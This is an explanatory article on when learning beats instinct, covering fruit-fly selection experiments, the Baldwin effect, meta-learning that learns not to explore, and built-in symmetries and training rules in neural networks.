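Suppose a fly must lay its eggs on one of two foods. Food A is better in a fraction $f$ of generations, where $f \geq 1/2$, and a single early experience indicates the better food with probability $r$. A fly with an inborn preference for A is right with probability $f$, while a fly that follows its experience is right with probability $r$, so learning is better only if $r > f$. Combining the two sources with Bayes' rule leads to the same choice, because an experience favouring B multiplies the odds of B by $r/(1-r)$, which outweighs the prior odds of $f/(1-f)$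 for A only if $r > f$.

With $f = 0.95$ and $r = 0.7$, the instinctive fly is right 95 per cent of the time and the learner 70 per cent. If $f$ then falls to 0.5, the instinctive fly is right half the time, while the learner stays at 70 per cent. This would be a wrong-environment failure by all three tests, with the learner as the control.

Dunlap's doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), reports that after 30 generations of flies in the experiment, whether learning or non-learning evolved depended on how the two variables interacted. Knowing how changeable an environment is therefore isn't enough to predict which will evolve.

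The calculation assumes the fly has only one experience. A fly that has several independent experiences can learn from them even when each is less reliable than the instinct. With $f = 0.95$, the prior odds in favour of A are 19 to 1, and each experience with $r = 0.7$ shifts them by a factor of 2.33. The fly needs four more experiences favouring B than favouring A to switch to B, which takes about ten experiences on average when B really is better. So a fly should learn from its experiences if it will live long enough to have thirty, but not if it will have only two.

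Learning ability may also have drawbacks that a comparison of $r$ and $f$ leaves out. In *Learning ability and longevity*, populations of flies selected for better learning lived on average 15 per cent shorter than unselected ones, and populations selected for long life showed almost 40 per cent less learning ability in a standard odour test. *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, a review of the fruit-fly work, reports that selection for tolerance of poor nutrition in larvae also reduced learning, and suggests that such trade-offs may partly explain why flies learn less well than they could. When the advantage of learning is small, these drawbacks may be enough to favour an instinct.

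Most evidence about how learning evolved is less direct than these experiments. *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) points out that comparing living species requires assumptions about past environments that are often unknowable. In a selection experiment, the researchers know the past environment because they made it. The paper also notes that the meaning of "change" differs markedly between theorists' models.

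### Learning one thing more easily than another

Selection can also leave an animal able to learn but bias what it learns about. Psychologists call this prepared learning. In the classic example, John Garcia and Robert Koelling reported in 1966 that rats readily learned to avoid a flavour followed by illness but not a light and noise followed by illness. When electric shocks replaced the illness, the pattern reversed.

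Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, produced a bias of this kind in the laboratory. They kept flies for 40 generations under every combination of reliable and unreliable odours and colours. Flies evolved to learn about odour better than colour where odours were reliable, and about colour better than odour where colours were reliable. Dunlap told her university's news service (UMSL, 2014) that the key variable in the model was the reliability of the association "between stimulus, action and consequence".

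After the environment changes, a learning bias should do less harm than a fixed action. If colour becomes the only useful cue, a fly from a line selected on odour can in principle still learn to use it, but more slowly than a fly from a line selected on colour.

Heyes, Chater and Dwyer argue in *Sinking In* that evolution acts mainly on peripheral parts of cognition, such as what an animal attends to, rather than on learning itself. They contend that Garcia's effect has not held up, and that attention, not a special learning mechanism, explains why animals learn to fear some things more readily than others. The fly experiments show that selection can change what flies learn best, but the change could be in perception, attention or learning. If it is in attention, making the neglected cue more conspicuous might overcome it.

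### From learning to instinct

In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed a way for learned behaviour to become instinctive without parents passing on what they had learned. Turney divides this Baldwin effect into two parts. First, learning lets an animal with a partial instinct fill in what is missing, so the partial instinct helps it survive. Second, because learning takes time and energy and involves mistakes, animals that need less of it leave more offspring in a stable environment, and the instinct gradually becomes more complete.

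Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan built the first computer model of this in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each of 1,000 simulated individuals has 20 switches, and only closing all of them brings a reward. A gene sets each switch to closed (1), to open (0), or to undecided (?). The individual may try up to 1,000 random settings of its undecided switches. If it finds the right setting on guess $i$, its fitness is

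$$F = 1 + 19\,\frac{1000-i}{1000},$$

and if it never does, its fitness is 1. A full instinct, with all 20 genes at 1, needs no guesses and has a fitness of 20.

Without undecided genes, the chance that a random individual has all 20 right is less than one in a million. A population of 1,000 evolving for 50 generations tries at most 50,000 combinations, so it would almost certainly not find the reward, and selection would have nothing to favour. If half of all genes start undecided and a quarter start wrong, about three individuals in 1,000 have no wrong genes and therefore some chance of succeeding. Their descendants spread, and after 50 generations the wrong genes have nearly disappeared. An average individual then has eleven correct genes and nine undecided ones.

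Inman Harvey later ran Hinton and Nowlan's model for 500 generations. The number of undecided genes rose, then fell, and kept falling after the point where their run had ended, but never reached zero. Harvey attributed the remaining ones to random mutation, which keeps reintroducing them. The fitness formula also shows that selection opposes them only weakly towards the end.

| Undecided genes | Average guesses used | Expected fitness |
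|---|---|---|
| 9 | 439 | 11.6 |
| 8 | 251 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 19.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 19.96 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 |

Going from nine undecided genes to eight raises expected fitness by nearly a third. Removing the last one raises it by 0.2 per cent.

Now suppose the environment changes so that one of the twenty switches must be open. The individual with the full instinct drops from a fitness of 20 to 1, and it can't recover by guessing because it has no undecided genes. An individual with nine undecided genes has a 45 per cent chance that the changed switch is among them, and its fitness then stays at 11.6. Averaged over the twenty possible changes, its fitness is about 5.8. The full instinct was better while the environment stayed the same, but the more undecided genes selection had removed, the worse the population would do after the change.

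Turney compares instinct to a strong bias and learning to a weak one, and uses the model to recommend that an algorithm that adjusts its own bias start with a weak one and gradually strengthen it. This is good advice when the target of the search doesn't move. If the target does move, an algorithm that has followed this advice will be most rigid just after the longest stable period.

Evidence from real animals is thinner. Heyes and colleagues consider the Baldwin effect a plausible explanation for complex traits but write that there is little direct evidence for it. *Evolutionary ecology of learning* describes what it calls the first direct evidence for a related idea, from an experiment in which learning sped up genetic change in some circumstances and slowed it in others. A slowdown makes sense because animals that all learn the right behaviour do equally well whatever preference they were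 born with, so selection has less to act on.

### Meta-learning as the same choice

Meta-learning has an outer loop that resembles evolution and an inner loop that resembles a lifetime. In the outer loop, a training algorithm adjusts a network's weights over thousands of tasks. In the inner loop, the network faces a single task for a fixed number of steps. In the memory-based version, the weights stay the same during the inner loop, so the network can learn only by carrying information forward in its internal activity, as Wang and colleagues' bandit agents did.

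Meta-learning need not produce a network that learns, even though people usually describe it as "learning to learn". The outer loop favours whichever weights collect the most reward over the training tasks. If ignoring all experience works best on average, training should produce a network that ignores it. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) investigated when this happens. They expected it to depend on how much the tasks differ, how long each takes to learn, and how long the agent lives.

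Lange and Sprekeler show that a meta-trained network that doesn't adapt can be the best possible result for its training tasks. Other researchers had treated the lack of adaptation as a fault to be repaired, but this finding makes it harder to blame the training algorithm if the network later fails on other tasks.

### A bandit in which learning may not pay

Their first task is a two-armed bandit. The safe arm always pays 0. The uncertain arm has a mean payout $\mu$ that stays the same for the agent's whole life but differs from one life to the next. Nature draws it from a normal distribution,

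$$\mu \sim \mathcal{N}(-1, \sigma_p^2),$$

and each pull then pays $\mu$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_l$. On average the uncertain arm is worse, but if $\sigma_p$ is large there will be many lives in which it is better. A large $\sigma_l$ means that an agent needs many pulls to find out.

Lange and Sprekeler consider agents that pull the uncertain arm $n$ times and then keep whichever arm looks better for the rest of a life of $T$ pulls. The best number of exploratory pulls is

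$$n^\star = \arg\max_n \Big[-n + \mathbb{E}_{\mu,r}\big[(T-n)\,\mu\; p(\hat\mu > 0)\big]\Big],$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the agent's estimate of $\mu$ after exploring. The first term is the price of exploration, since each exploratory pull loses 1 on average. The second is what the agent earns on the remaining $T-n$ pulls, when it takes the uncertain arm only if its estimate is above 0.

The expectation can be worked out exactly. Before the agent starts, its future estimate $\hat\mu$ has a normal distribution with mean $-1$ and variance

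$$s_n^2 = \frac{\sigma_p^4}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_l^2/n},$$

so the expected total reward is

$$-n + (T-n)\left[s_n\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{s_n}\right) - \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{s_n}\right)\right].$$

Here $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point, and $\Phi$ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The term in square brackets is the value of being able to choose, and it grows with $s_n$, which measures how far exploration is likely to move the agent's estimate.

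If $\sigma_p = 0.5$, the uncertain arm is better in about one life in 44, by an average of only about 0.19 per pull. Even if a single pull revealed $\mu$ exactly, exploring would increase the expected reward only in lives of at least 237 pulls. If $\sigma_p = 2$, the uncertain arm is better in 31 per cent of lives, by an average of 1.28 per pull. With noise of $\sigma_l = 2$ and a life of 100 pulls, the best plan is to explore for four pulls, which gives an average total reward of 26.9.

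Not learning can be optimal for two reasons. The safe arm may nearly always be the better one, which is the usual explanation for an instinct. Or the uncertain arm may often be better, but the agent would take too long to find out. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that hard-coded behaviours should include those too complex to learn in time as well as those that always work.

### A sharp boundary

As the noise grows, the best amount of exploration does not shrink smoothly from three pulls to two, then one, then none. The table gives expected total rewards for $\sigma_p = 1$ and a life of 100 pulls, calculated from the formula above.

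| Exploratory pulls | Noise variance 2 | Noise variance 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.03 | −0.37 |
| 2 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 0.49 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.18 | −0.38 |
| 5 | −0.34 | −0.86 |

The best number of exploratory pulls is three when the noise variance is 2 and zero when it is 2.5. Near the boundary between exploring and not exploring, an agent should either explore enough to learn something or not explore at all. A single pull is never the best choice there, because it sacrifices as much expected reward as any other pull and one noisy result rarely changes what the agent does next.

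Both columns have two peaks, one at zero and one at two or three. A network that never explores earns less if training pushes it towards one exploratory pull, even when three would earn more. Training that works by small improvements can therefore get stuck at zero.

Lange and Sprekeler looked for this in trained networks. They trained recurrent networks, which received their last action, last reward and the time as inputs, over a grid of values for $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_l$. The amount of exploration broadly matched the theory, including the boundary and how it moved as lives became longer. They then trained 1,000 networks, which differed only in their random starting conditions, on a task close to the boundary where learning was theoretically the better strategy. One group never pulled the uncertain arm, while the others explored by widely varying amounts. Further from the boundary, all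 1,000 networks adopted a similar strategy.

Two networks with the same design, the same training tasks and nearly the same reward in training may therefore react very differently to a shift, because only one of them still learns. For this reason, Lange and Sprekeler warn against drawing conclusions from averages over many training runs. An average of two exploratory pulls, for example, might not match the behaviour of any individual network.

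*A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* describes a similar obstacle in simulated evolution. At the start, the animals' networks are random and learning brings no benefit, so the time they spend learning may evolve towards zero. Selection for better learning is then weak, and the population can remain unable to learn. The simulations avoided this by giving every animal 20 learning episodes for the first 10,000 generations, then letting the number evolve for another 50,000. Learning then persisted in a broad range of environments. A population may therefore fail to evolve learning even where it would have been beneficial, because learning never got started.

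### What happens when the uncertain arm gets better

Suppose the agent was trained with $\sigma_p = 0.5$ and now meets lives with $\sigma_p = 2$. The uncertain arm's mean payout still averages −1 across lives, but it varies far more from one life to the next. An agent that always takes the safe arm used to earn about 0.4 less over 100 pulls than a player who knew the uncertain arm's mean from the start. It now earns about 40 less.

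Part of that loss is not due to the agent's bias, because no real agent knows the mean in advance. The right control is an agent trained in the new environment. The next table gives average total rewards over 100 pulls with noise of $\sigma_l = 2$.

| Agent | $\sigma_p = 0.5$ | $\sigma_p = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the safe arm | 0 | 0 |
| Explores for four pulls, then commits | −12.1 | 26.9 |
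| Knows the mean from the start | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The bias accounts for 26.9 of the loss of 39.6. The other 12.7 is the price of having to learn.

The opposite mistake is smaller but not trivial. An agent trained with $\sigma_p = 2$ and moved to $\sigma_p = 0.5$ loses 4 by exploring. In 13 per cent of lives, it also commits to the uncertain arm after lucky payouts and loses another 8.1 on average. An agent that could reverse that choice later would lose less. If an agent might face either environment, exploring is better on balance as long as more than 31 per cent of lives come from the one with $\sigma_p = 2$.

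Like the pessimistic agent that never tried its improved lever, an agent that always takes the safe arm can't notice the shift. But this agent doesn't need a pessimistic belief to avoid the other arm, because the outer loop has removed its exploration.

Lange and Sprekeler tested a network of this kind in lives where the uncertain arm was better, and it still took the safe arm every time. Its internal activity settled into a single pattern, while a network that had learned to learn settled into one of two patterns, depending on which arm was better. The single pattern is weaker evidence of rigidity than it may seem, because a network that always gets the same reward would show the same activity whether or not it could have used a different reward to adapt.

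Forcing the agent to try the arm would help, but not immediately. If the uncertain arm has an average reward of 1.28 and the noise is $\sigma_l = 2$, an ideal Bayesian agent with the narrow prior, $\sigma_p = 0.5$, needs about 13 forced pulls before its estimate rises above 0, compared with one for an agent with the wide prior.

### Agents trained for one lifetime and tested at another

A change in the horizon can make a trained strategy wrong even if every task stays the same. In the earlier bandit with $\sigma_p = 1$ and a noise variance of 2.5, the best agent for a life of 100 pulls never explores, while the best agent for a life of 200 pulls explores five times and earns 3.5 on average. The first agent misses this 3.5 if it gets 200 pulls, and the second loses 0.9 if it gets only 100.

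Lange and Sprekeler found the same pattern in a harder task, a small grid with three hidden goals. The low-reward goal was in the same square in every life. The medium-reward goal could be in any of five squares and the high-reward goal in any of eleven, mostly further away. An agent went back to the starting corner after reaching a goal, so once it knew the way it could collect the same reward repeatedly.

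The agents' strategies depended on the lifetime used in training. With short lifetimes, agents learned to walk straight to the low-reward goal repeatedly. With longer ones, they searched for the medium-reward goal, and with the longest, they searched for the high-reward goal and then took a shorter path to it each time. Near the end of a lifetime, when these agents no longer had time to reach a distant goal, they went to a nearer goal with a smaller reward.

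When the researchers tested all the agents for 100 steps, those trained on shorter lifetimes did progressively worse. For other training and test lifetimes, reward per step also fell as the gap between the two widened, whether the test lifetime was longer or shorter. An agent trained on ten-step lifetimes that keeps collecting the smallest reward for 100 steps clearly fails because its environment has changed. Its habit was right for a short lifetime, but agents trained on longer lifetimes earn more over the same 100 steps.

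Engineers want a robot to adapt within a few trials because every failed trial risks damage, so they have reason to train it for short horizons. Lange and Sprekeler point out that this favours fixed habits and too little exploration to find the best behaviour. They also suspect, but have not tested, that the length of time an environment stays similar has the same effect as the length of a lifetime. If they are right, an agent trained where conditions change quickly may not learn even after conditions become stable.

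### Baxter's guarantee

Baxter's theorem is the standard account of why a bias learned from some tasks should work on others. In his model, an environment is a probability distribution $Q$ over tasks. The meta-learner has a family of hypothesis sets to choose from, and each set $H$ is one possible bias. The quality of a bias is the average error of the best hypothesis it contains:

$$\mathrm{er}_Q(H) = \mathbb{E}_{P\sim Q}\Big[\inf_{h\in H}\mathrm{er}_P(h)\Big],$$

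where $P$ is a task and $\mathrm{er}_P(h)$ the error of hypothesis $h$ on it. The meta-learner can't compute this, but it can measure the average error on the training tasks. Baxter proved that with enough tasks, and enough examples of each, the two averages will very probably be within $\epsilon$ of each other for every set in the family.

In a simplified case with 1,000 candidate sets, where the meta-learner can measure the error on each training task exactly, 496 tasks are enough for 95 per cent confidence that no set's true error is more than 0.1 above its measured error. Halving the margin to 0.05 takes about four times as many tasks.

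Instinct is an extreme case in this model. If one hypothesis works for every training task, a set containing only that hypothesis has no error, and the learner needs no data on a new task. But a learner can't always quickly find the right hypothesis in a set with a low average error, so the theorem guarantees only that the set contains a good one.

The guarantee requires the new tasks to come from the same $Q$. If they come from $Q'$ instead, and errors lie between 0 and 1, then

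$$\mathrm{er}_{Q'}(H) \le \mathrm{er}_Q(H) + \mathrm{TV}(Q, Q'),$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$ is again the total variation distance. If a tenth of the new tasks are of a kind that never occurred in training, the guarantee loosens by up to 0.1. If all of them are, it says nothing. Baxter's theorem is about prediction, and the bound of Simchowitz and colleagues for agents that act multiplies the same distance by the square of the horizon.

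### Meta-trained systems outside their task distribution

How a meta-trained system handles tasks outside its training distribution depends on the algorithm that training produced, and several studies have examined this directly.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) found that memory-based agents behave much like ideal Bayesian learners whose prior is the training distribution. When that distribution changes, their prior no longer matches it, which fits the results of Wang and colleagues' experiment with linked arms.

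Training on a few tasks can produce a particularly brittle prior. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to continue sequences of examples. Each sequence came from one of a limited number of linear rules with several inputs. When training included few rules, the network behaved like a Bayesian who believed no other rules existed, and it could not solve new ones. Above a certain number of rules, it behaved like a learner that considers every linear rule possible, and it solved new ones.

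In the second result, the network succeeded on rules outside its training set, although the training data didn't require it to. A Bayesian learner that knew exactly which rules had occurred in training would have done slightly better on those rules and failed on the new ones. But the new rules had the same form as the old ones, so the experiment doesn't show that such a network could handle rules of a different form.

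The ability to handle new rules can also disappear with more training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) models the choice between memorising the training tasks and using a general strategy as a trade-off between accuracy on those tasks and complexity. Memorising is more complex, so networks tend to find the general strategy first and may switch to memorising later. The switch happens later when the tasks are more varied, and the delay grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. This resembles the second part of the Baldwin effect. When the set of tasks is stable, continued optimisation replaces a general ability with one that fits those tasks better, and the loss becomes apparent only when a new task arrives.

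The image classifier in the 2026 experiment on latent Bayesian tracking partly recovered from an abrupt change after training only on gradual ones. It had two advantages that the bandit agents lack. It kept receiving labels regardless of its predictions, and its updating method had learned how to follow a change rather than whether to look for one.

Another option is to keep training the weights in the new environment. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) compares algorithms that in theory can adapt to any task with algorithms that can't, such as memory-based agents with frozen weights. On tasks from outside the training distribution, the first kind usually adapted and the second did not. When the second kind kept updating all its parts, it adapted at least as well as the first.

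Some of the agents that could adapt in theory still failed, partly because they explored poorly. For example, a bandit agent that always takes the safe arm can't learn from further training, because its reward never changes. Robust meta-training tries to prevent this by preparing agents for a wider or harsher range of tasks before the shift.

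## Biases built into network architectures and training algorithms

Training changes a network's weights but not its architecture or the training algorithm, so further training can correct only the biases in the weights. Engineers choose the built-in biases to suit a particular problem, and those biases remain when someone uses the same design for another.

### Convolution and equivariance

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter is a grid of weights that responds to a pattern such as an edge, and the network uses the same weights at every position. A 5-by-5 filter fits into a 28-by-28 image in 576 positions, so learning a separate detector for each position would take 14,400 weights for one pattern instead of 25. The convolutional network also needs fewer examples, because a pattern in the left corner trains the same weights that detect it in the right corner.

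When the pattern moves, the filter's response moves with it. This property is called equivariance. A function $f$ is equivariant to a group of transformations if

$$f(gx) = g f(x)$$

for every input $x$ and every transformation $g$ in the group. In the special case of invariance, $f(gx) = f(x)$, so the output doesn't change at all. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, use molecules as an example. If a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same, while the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A standard network that receives the atoms' coordinates as plain numbers has to learn the same physics again for many orientations.

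Suppose 100 shapes each appear in four orientations, and the correct label never depends on the orientation. A learner with no built-in assumptions needs labels for all 400 pictures, but a rotation-invariant learner needs only 100, one per shape. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) measures this kind of reduction in data for symmetry groups of different sizes. It also includes a control missing from earlier comparisons, a network with an equally large symmetry that doesn't match the task. This control helps separate the benefit of the right symmetry from the benefit of any constraint.

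Standard components often break a symmetry. For example, many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Rotating the arrow (1, 1) by 180 degrees gives (−1, −1), which ReLU changes to (0, 0). Applying ReLU first and then rotating gives (−1, −1) instead. Engineers therefore need special layers to keep a rotational symmetry exact, and these are usually slower.

### A classifier that ignores rotation

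A network whose output stays the same when an image is rotated works well for recognizing machine parts that arrive on a conveyor belt at any angle. If an engineer reuses the design to read printed digits, it can't tell a 6 from a 9, because each is the other upside down. More training data doesn't help, because the architecture forces the network to give both the same output.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, calculated the lowest error such a network can reach. They group each input with all its transformed versions into a set called an orbit. An invariant network gives everything in an orbit $O$ the same label, so it does best to choose the most common one. With a finite number of inputs, the result is

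$$\text{error} \ge \sum_O \Big[P(O) - \max_y P(O, y)\Big],$$

where $P(O)$ is the probability that an input belongs to the orbit and $P(O,y)$ the probability that it belongs to the orbit and has label $y$. If all ten digits are equally common, 6s and 9s make up a fifth of the data and the network gets at least half of them wrong, so its error is at least 10 per cent.

They tested this with a network that is unaffected by quarter turns and mirror flips. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of an ordinary convolutional network.

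| Digit | Printed, ordinary network | Printed, invariant network | Handwritten, ordinary network | Handwritten, invariant network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.6 | 92.5 | 98.2 | 96.2 |
| 6 | 94.9 | 63.1 | 98.0 | 93.7 |
| 9 | 96.1 | 76.2 | 96.8 | 95.3 |
| 2 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 91.8 |
| 8 | 93.7 | 95.9 | 97.0 | 97.7 |

The invariant network's accuracy on printed digits slightly exceeded the calculated limit of 90 per cent, probably because an upside-down 9 differs a little from a 6 in some fonts. An 8 has this symmetry, and the invariant network classified 8s more accurately than the ordinary one. Accuracy fell on handwritten 2s because a flipped 2 can look like a 5.

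The calculation assumes that the mix of inputs is the same in training and in use. If the mix changes, the error can rise above the limit. Suppose 18 per cent of the digits are 6s and 2 per cent are 9s. The network does best to label every 6 and 9 as a 6, which gives an error of 2 per cent. If the two frequencies then swap, its error rises to 18 per cent, and retraining can bring it back to 2 per cent but no lower.

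A similar limit applies when the output is a number. If the correct answer is 2 for an upright object and 6 for the same object upside down, and both orientations are equally common, the best single answer is 4, which gives the lowest possible mean squared error, also 4. In general, the limit is the variance of the correct answers within each orbit, averaged over orbits.

### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

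A single symmetry can be right for some inputs and wrong for others. Wang, Zhu and colleagues therefore classify each combination of an input and a transformation:

- Equivariance is correct if the transformed input also occurs in the data and its true answer changes as the network assumes. A 0 turned upside down is still a 0.
- It is incorrect if the transformed input occurs but has some other answer, as when a 6 turns into a 9.
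- It is extrinsic if the transformed input never occurs. Nobody prints a 4 upside down, so the data contain no evidence about what an upside-down 4 should be.

Extrinsic equivariance can be harmless or even helpful. The invariant network classified printed 4s about as well as the ordinary one. But extrinsic equivariance can also remove information that would have made a task easy. For example, suppose two points above a horizontal plane belong to one class and two points below it belong to another. A linear classifier can separate them by height alone, but a classifier that treats a point and its mirror image across the plane alike can't use height. It has only the points' horizontal positions, which form a square with opposite corners in the same class, so no straight line can classify more than three of the four correctly.

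In a similar case, a simulated robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right in a workspace whose two sides were different shades of grey. A network with left–right mirror symmetry could tell the sides apart only by their shades. It succeeded in 71.5 per cent of tests, compared with 99.5 per cent for an ordinary network, which could distinguish left from right directly.

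A change in the environment can alter whether a symmetry built into a network is correct. The energy of a molecule doesn't depend on its orientation if nothing outside acts on it. In an electric field it often does, and a network whose predictions don't change with rotation then gives wrong energies unless it also receives the direction of the field as an input. A symmetry is extrinsic if it turns the training inputs into ones that don't occur in the data, as when a network treats an upside-down 4 as a 4 but all the digits in the data are upright. If upside-down digits start to appear, that assumption becomes useful, but no one could have told from the original data whether it would help or harm.

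A built-in symmetry can also protect a system when its environment changes, by keeping it from learning a bias that would then be harmful. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) describes an algorithm that is trained on a family of probability distributions to draw random samples from similar ones. A version with built-in equivariance to scale performed somewhat worse on the training family than a version without it, but generalised better to modified families. The proposed explanation is that the non-equivariant version had learned the typical scale of the training family, which was useful there but misleading elsewhere.

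### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A vision transformer has fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network. It cuts the image into patches and learns from data which patches should influence one another. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) compared the two designs after pretraining on ImageNet (about 1.3 million images), a larger version of ImageNet (about 14 million), and Google's private JFT collection (about 300 million). It also used random subsets of 9, 30 and 90 million JFT images.

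The ResNets, a type of convolutional network, did better with the smaller datasets, and the transformers did better with the larger ones. On the smaller datasets, transformers overfitted more than ResNets that needed a similar amount of computation. On ImageNet alone, large transformers did worse than smaller ones. The study concluded that convolution is useful when data are scarce, but that learning the relevant patterns directly is enough, and even beneficial, when data are plentiful.

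Later work weakened both parts of this conclusion. According to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), ResNets reached similar accuracy once researchers trained them with modern methods, and results from a transformer called DeiT challenged the claim that transformers need enormous pretraining sets. Part of the original difference therefore came from training methods.

*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measured how closely networks follow a symmetry, a property called equivariance. The size of the network, the amount of data and the training method could all affect this more than the architecture did. Even networks designed to be equivariant were not perfectly so, partly because of operations such as ReLU. All types of network were less equivariant on test images and unfamiliar kinds of image than on their training data. A network that has learned a symmetry from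 data may therefore follow it less closely when the data shifts.

### Whether built-in symmetry still pays at scale

Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that building human knowledge into a system helps at first, but that general methods work better in the long run as computing power grows. Recent experiments test this argument on physical problems, which should favour built-in knowledge because their symmetries are known and exact.

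In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict how rigid objects move and collide. They compared an ordinary transformer with one equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in position. Turning a scene on its side would normally change how the objects fall, so to keep the symmetry correct, the researchers treated the direction of gravity as part of the scene and rotated it with everything else.

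With training budgets from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, the equivariant transformer had about half the error of the ordinary one. If $C$ is the number of operations, the fitted errors were

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}.$$

The first formula implies that the ordinary transformer needs about 13 times the computation to halve its error. Some of this advantage may disappear in practice, because two networks that use the same number of operations could differ up to tenfold in training time. If the formulas are exact, the two curves cross near $10^{27}$ operations, but the exponents are too uncertain to tell whether they cross at all.

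The ordinary transformer became as data-efficient as the equivariant one when Brehmer and colleagues randomly rotated, reflected and shifted the training scenes, a method called data augmentation, provided that it went through the data thousands of times. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* reports that networks trained with augmentation never reached the target accuracy where the equivariant network did. But according to the same paper, the equivariant network in effect averaged over all transformed versions of each test input, while the augmented network processed only one.

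*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) reports a larger advantage for built-in symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained networks on up to 34 million examples to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. They fitted each network's error to $F/C^{\gamma}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation and a larger $\gamma$ means that the error falls faster as computation increases. The last column of the table is calculated from $\gamma$.

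| Network | How it handles rotation | $\gamma$ | Computation needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No built-in symmetry | 0.142 | 132 times as much |
| EGNN | Features that rotate like arrows | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which don't change | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | More detailed directional features | 0.403 | 6 times |

On these figures, the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale, the opposite of what Sutton's argument implies. However, the networks differ in more than symmetry. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh gave eSEN more detailed directional features, its exponent improved, although both versions had built-in rotational symmetry. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from how much geometric information each network can represent. The models were also small enough to fit on one graphics processor, so the trend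 might not continue at industrial scale.

The developers of AlphaFold 3, a system that predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, found that it didn't need built-in rotational symmetry and left it out to simplify the design. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe this as part of a wider trend. Equivariant networks, which have such symmetries built in, are often slower and harder to train, and engineers' time may be scarcer than computing power. They also report that in some experiments an equivariant network improved faster as data increased, while data augmentation gave better accuracy on small datasets. These results contradict the usual expectation that built-in knowledge helps most when data are scarce. They conclude that the evidence conflicts and that a general rule for or against equivariance is unhelpful.

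### Training rules tuned for Atari games

Training algorithms have built-in biases too. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined four rules that researchers commonly used to train agents on Atari video games. They replaced each with a method that adjusts to the task.

Reward clipping limits every reward to the range from −1 to 1. Some games give single points and others give thousands, and clipping lets the same training settings work for both. But it changes the agent's objective. If one action gives 10 points a fifth of the time and another gives 1 point half the time, the first averages 2 points and the second 0.5. After clipping, the averages are 0.2 and 0.5, so the agent learns to prefer the worse action. PopArt, the replacement for clipping, keeps rewards at their true relative sizes and divides the agent's predictions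 by a running estimate of their spread. If the spread doubles, PopArt halves the weights in the network's last layer so that the predictions, measured in points, don't change.

A fixed discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies the value of a reward by $\gamma$ for every step the agent must wait for it. This makes learning easier but limits how far ahead the agent looks (its horizon) to roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or about 100 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.99. In the adaptive version, the agent adjusts $\gamma$ during training according to how the change affects its undiscounted reward. The horizon grew to nearly 1,000 steps or more on some Atari games, such as *Robotank*, and shrank on others.

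Action repeats make the agent carry out each chosen action four times before choosing again. This saves computation and may help the agent explore, but it can also make precise movements difficult. In a small test problem, the agent moves around a ring of 11 positions and is rewarded only if it stops at the last one. An agent that always moves four positions at a time passes the last position twice before landing on it on its eighth move. The adaptive agent learned how long to repeat each action.

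The fourth rule is a standard way of preparing the images. Researchers shrank each image to 84 by 84 pixels, removed the colour and gave the agent the last four together. The replacement network received full-size colour images and had a memory, so it could learn what to retain from earlier images.

Hessel and colleagues trained agents on 57 Atari games, with eight runs per game, and compared the fully adaptive agent with agents that used one of the old rules.

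| Rule tuned for Atari | Adaptive replacement | Better overall on Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Reward clipping | PopArt | Clipping, by a clear margin |
| Fixed discount | Discount adjusted during training | Adaptive, slightly |
| Four repeats of each action | Learned number of repeats | Fixed, slightly |
| Standard image preparation | Full images and a memory | Adaptive |

Clipping and PopArt both put rewards on a common scale, but clipping probably had a further effect. It counts how often rewards arrive instead of adding up points, which seems to be a good substitute in many Atari games. In *Centipede* and several others, however, agents with clipping got stuck in poor strategies and PopArt did much better.

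Simply removing a rule usually didn't work. Agents without discounting or rescaling of rewards did very badly overall, although the undiscounted agent beat some of the best agents of the time at *Bowling*. Agents that chose a new action at every frame learned well at first but stopped improving earlier.

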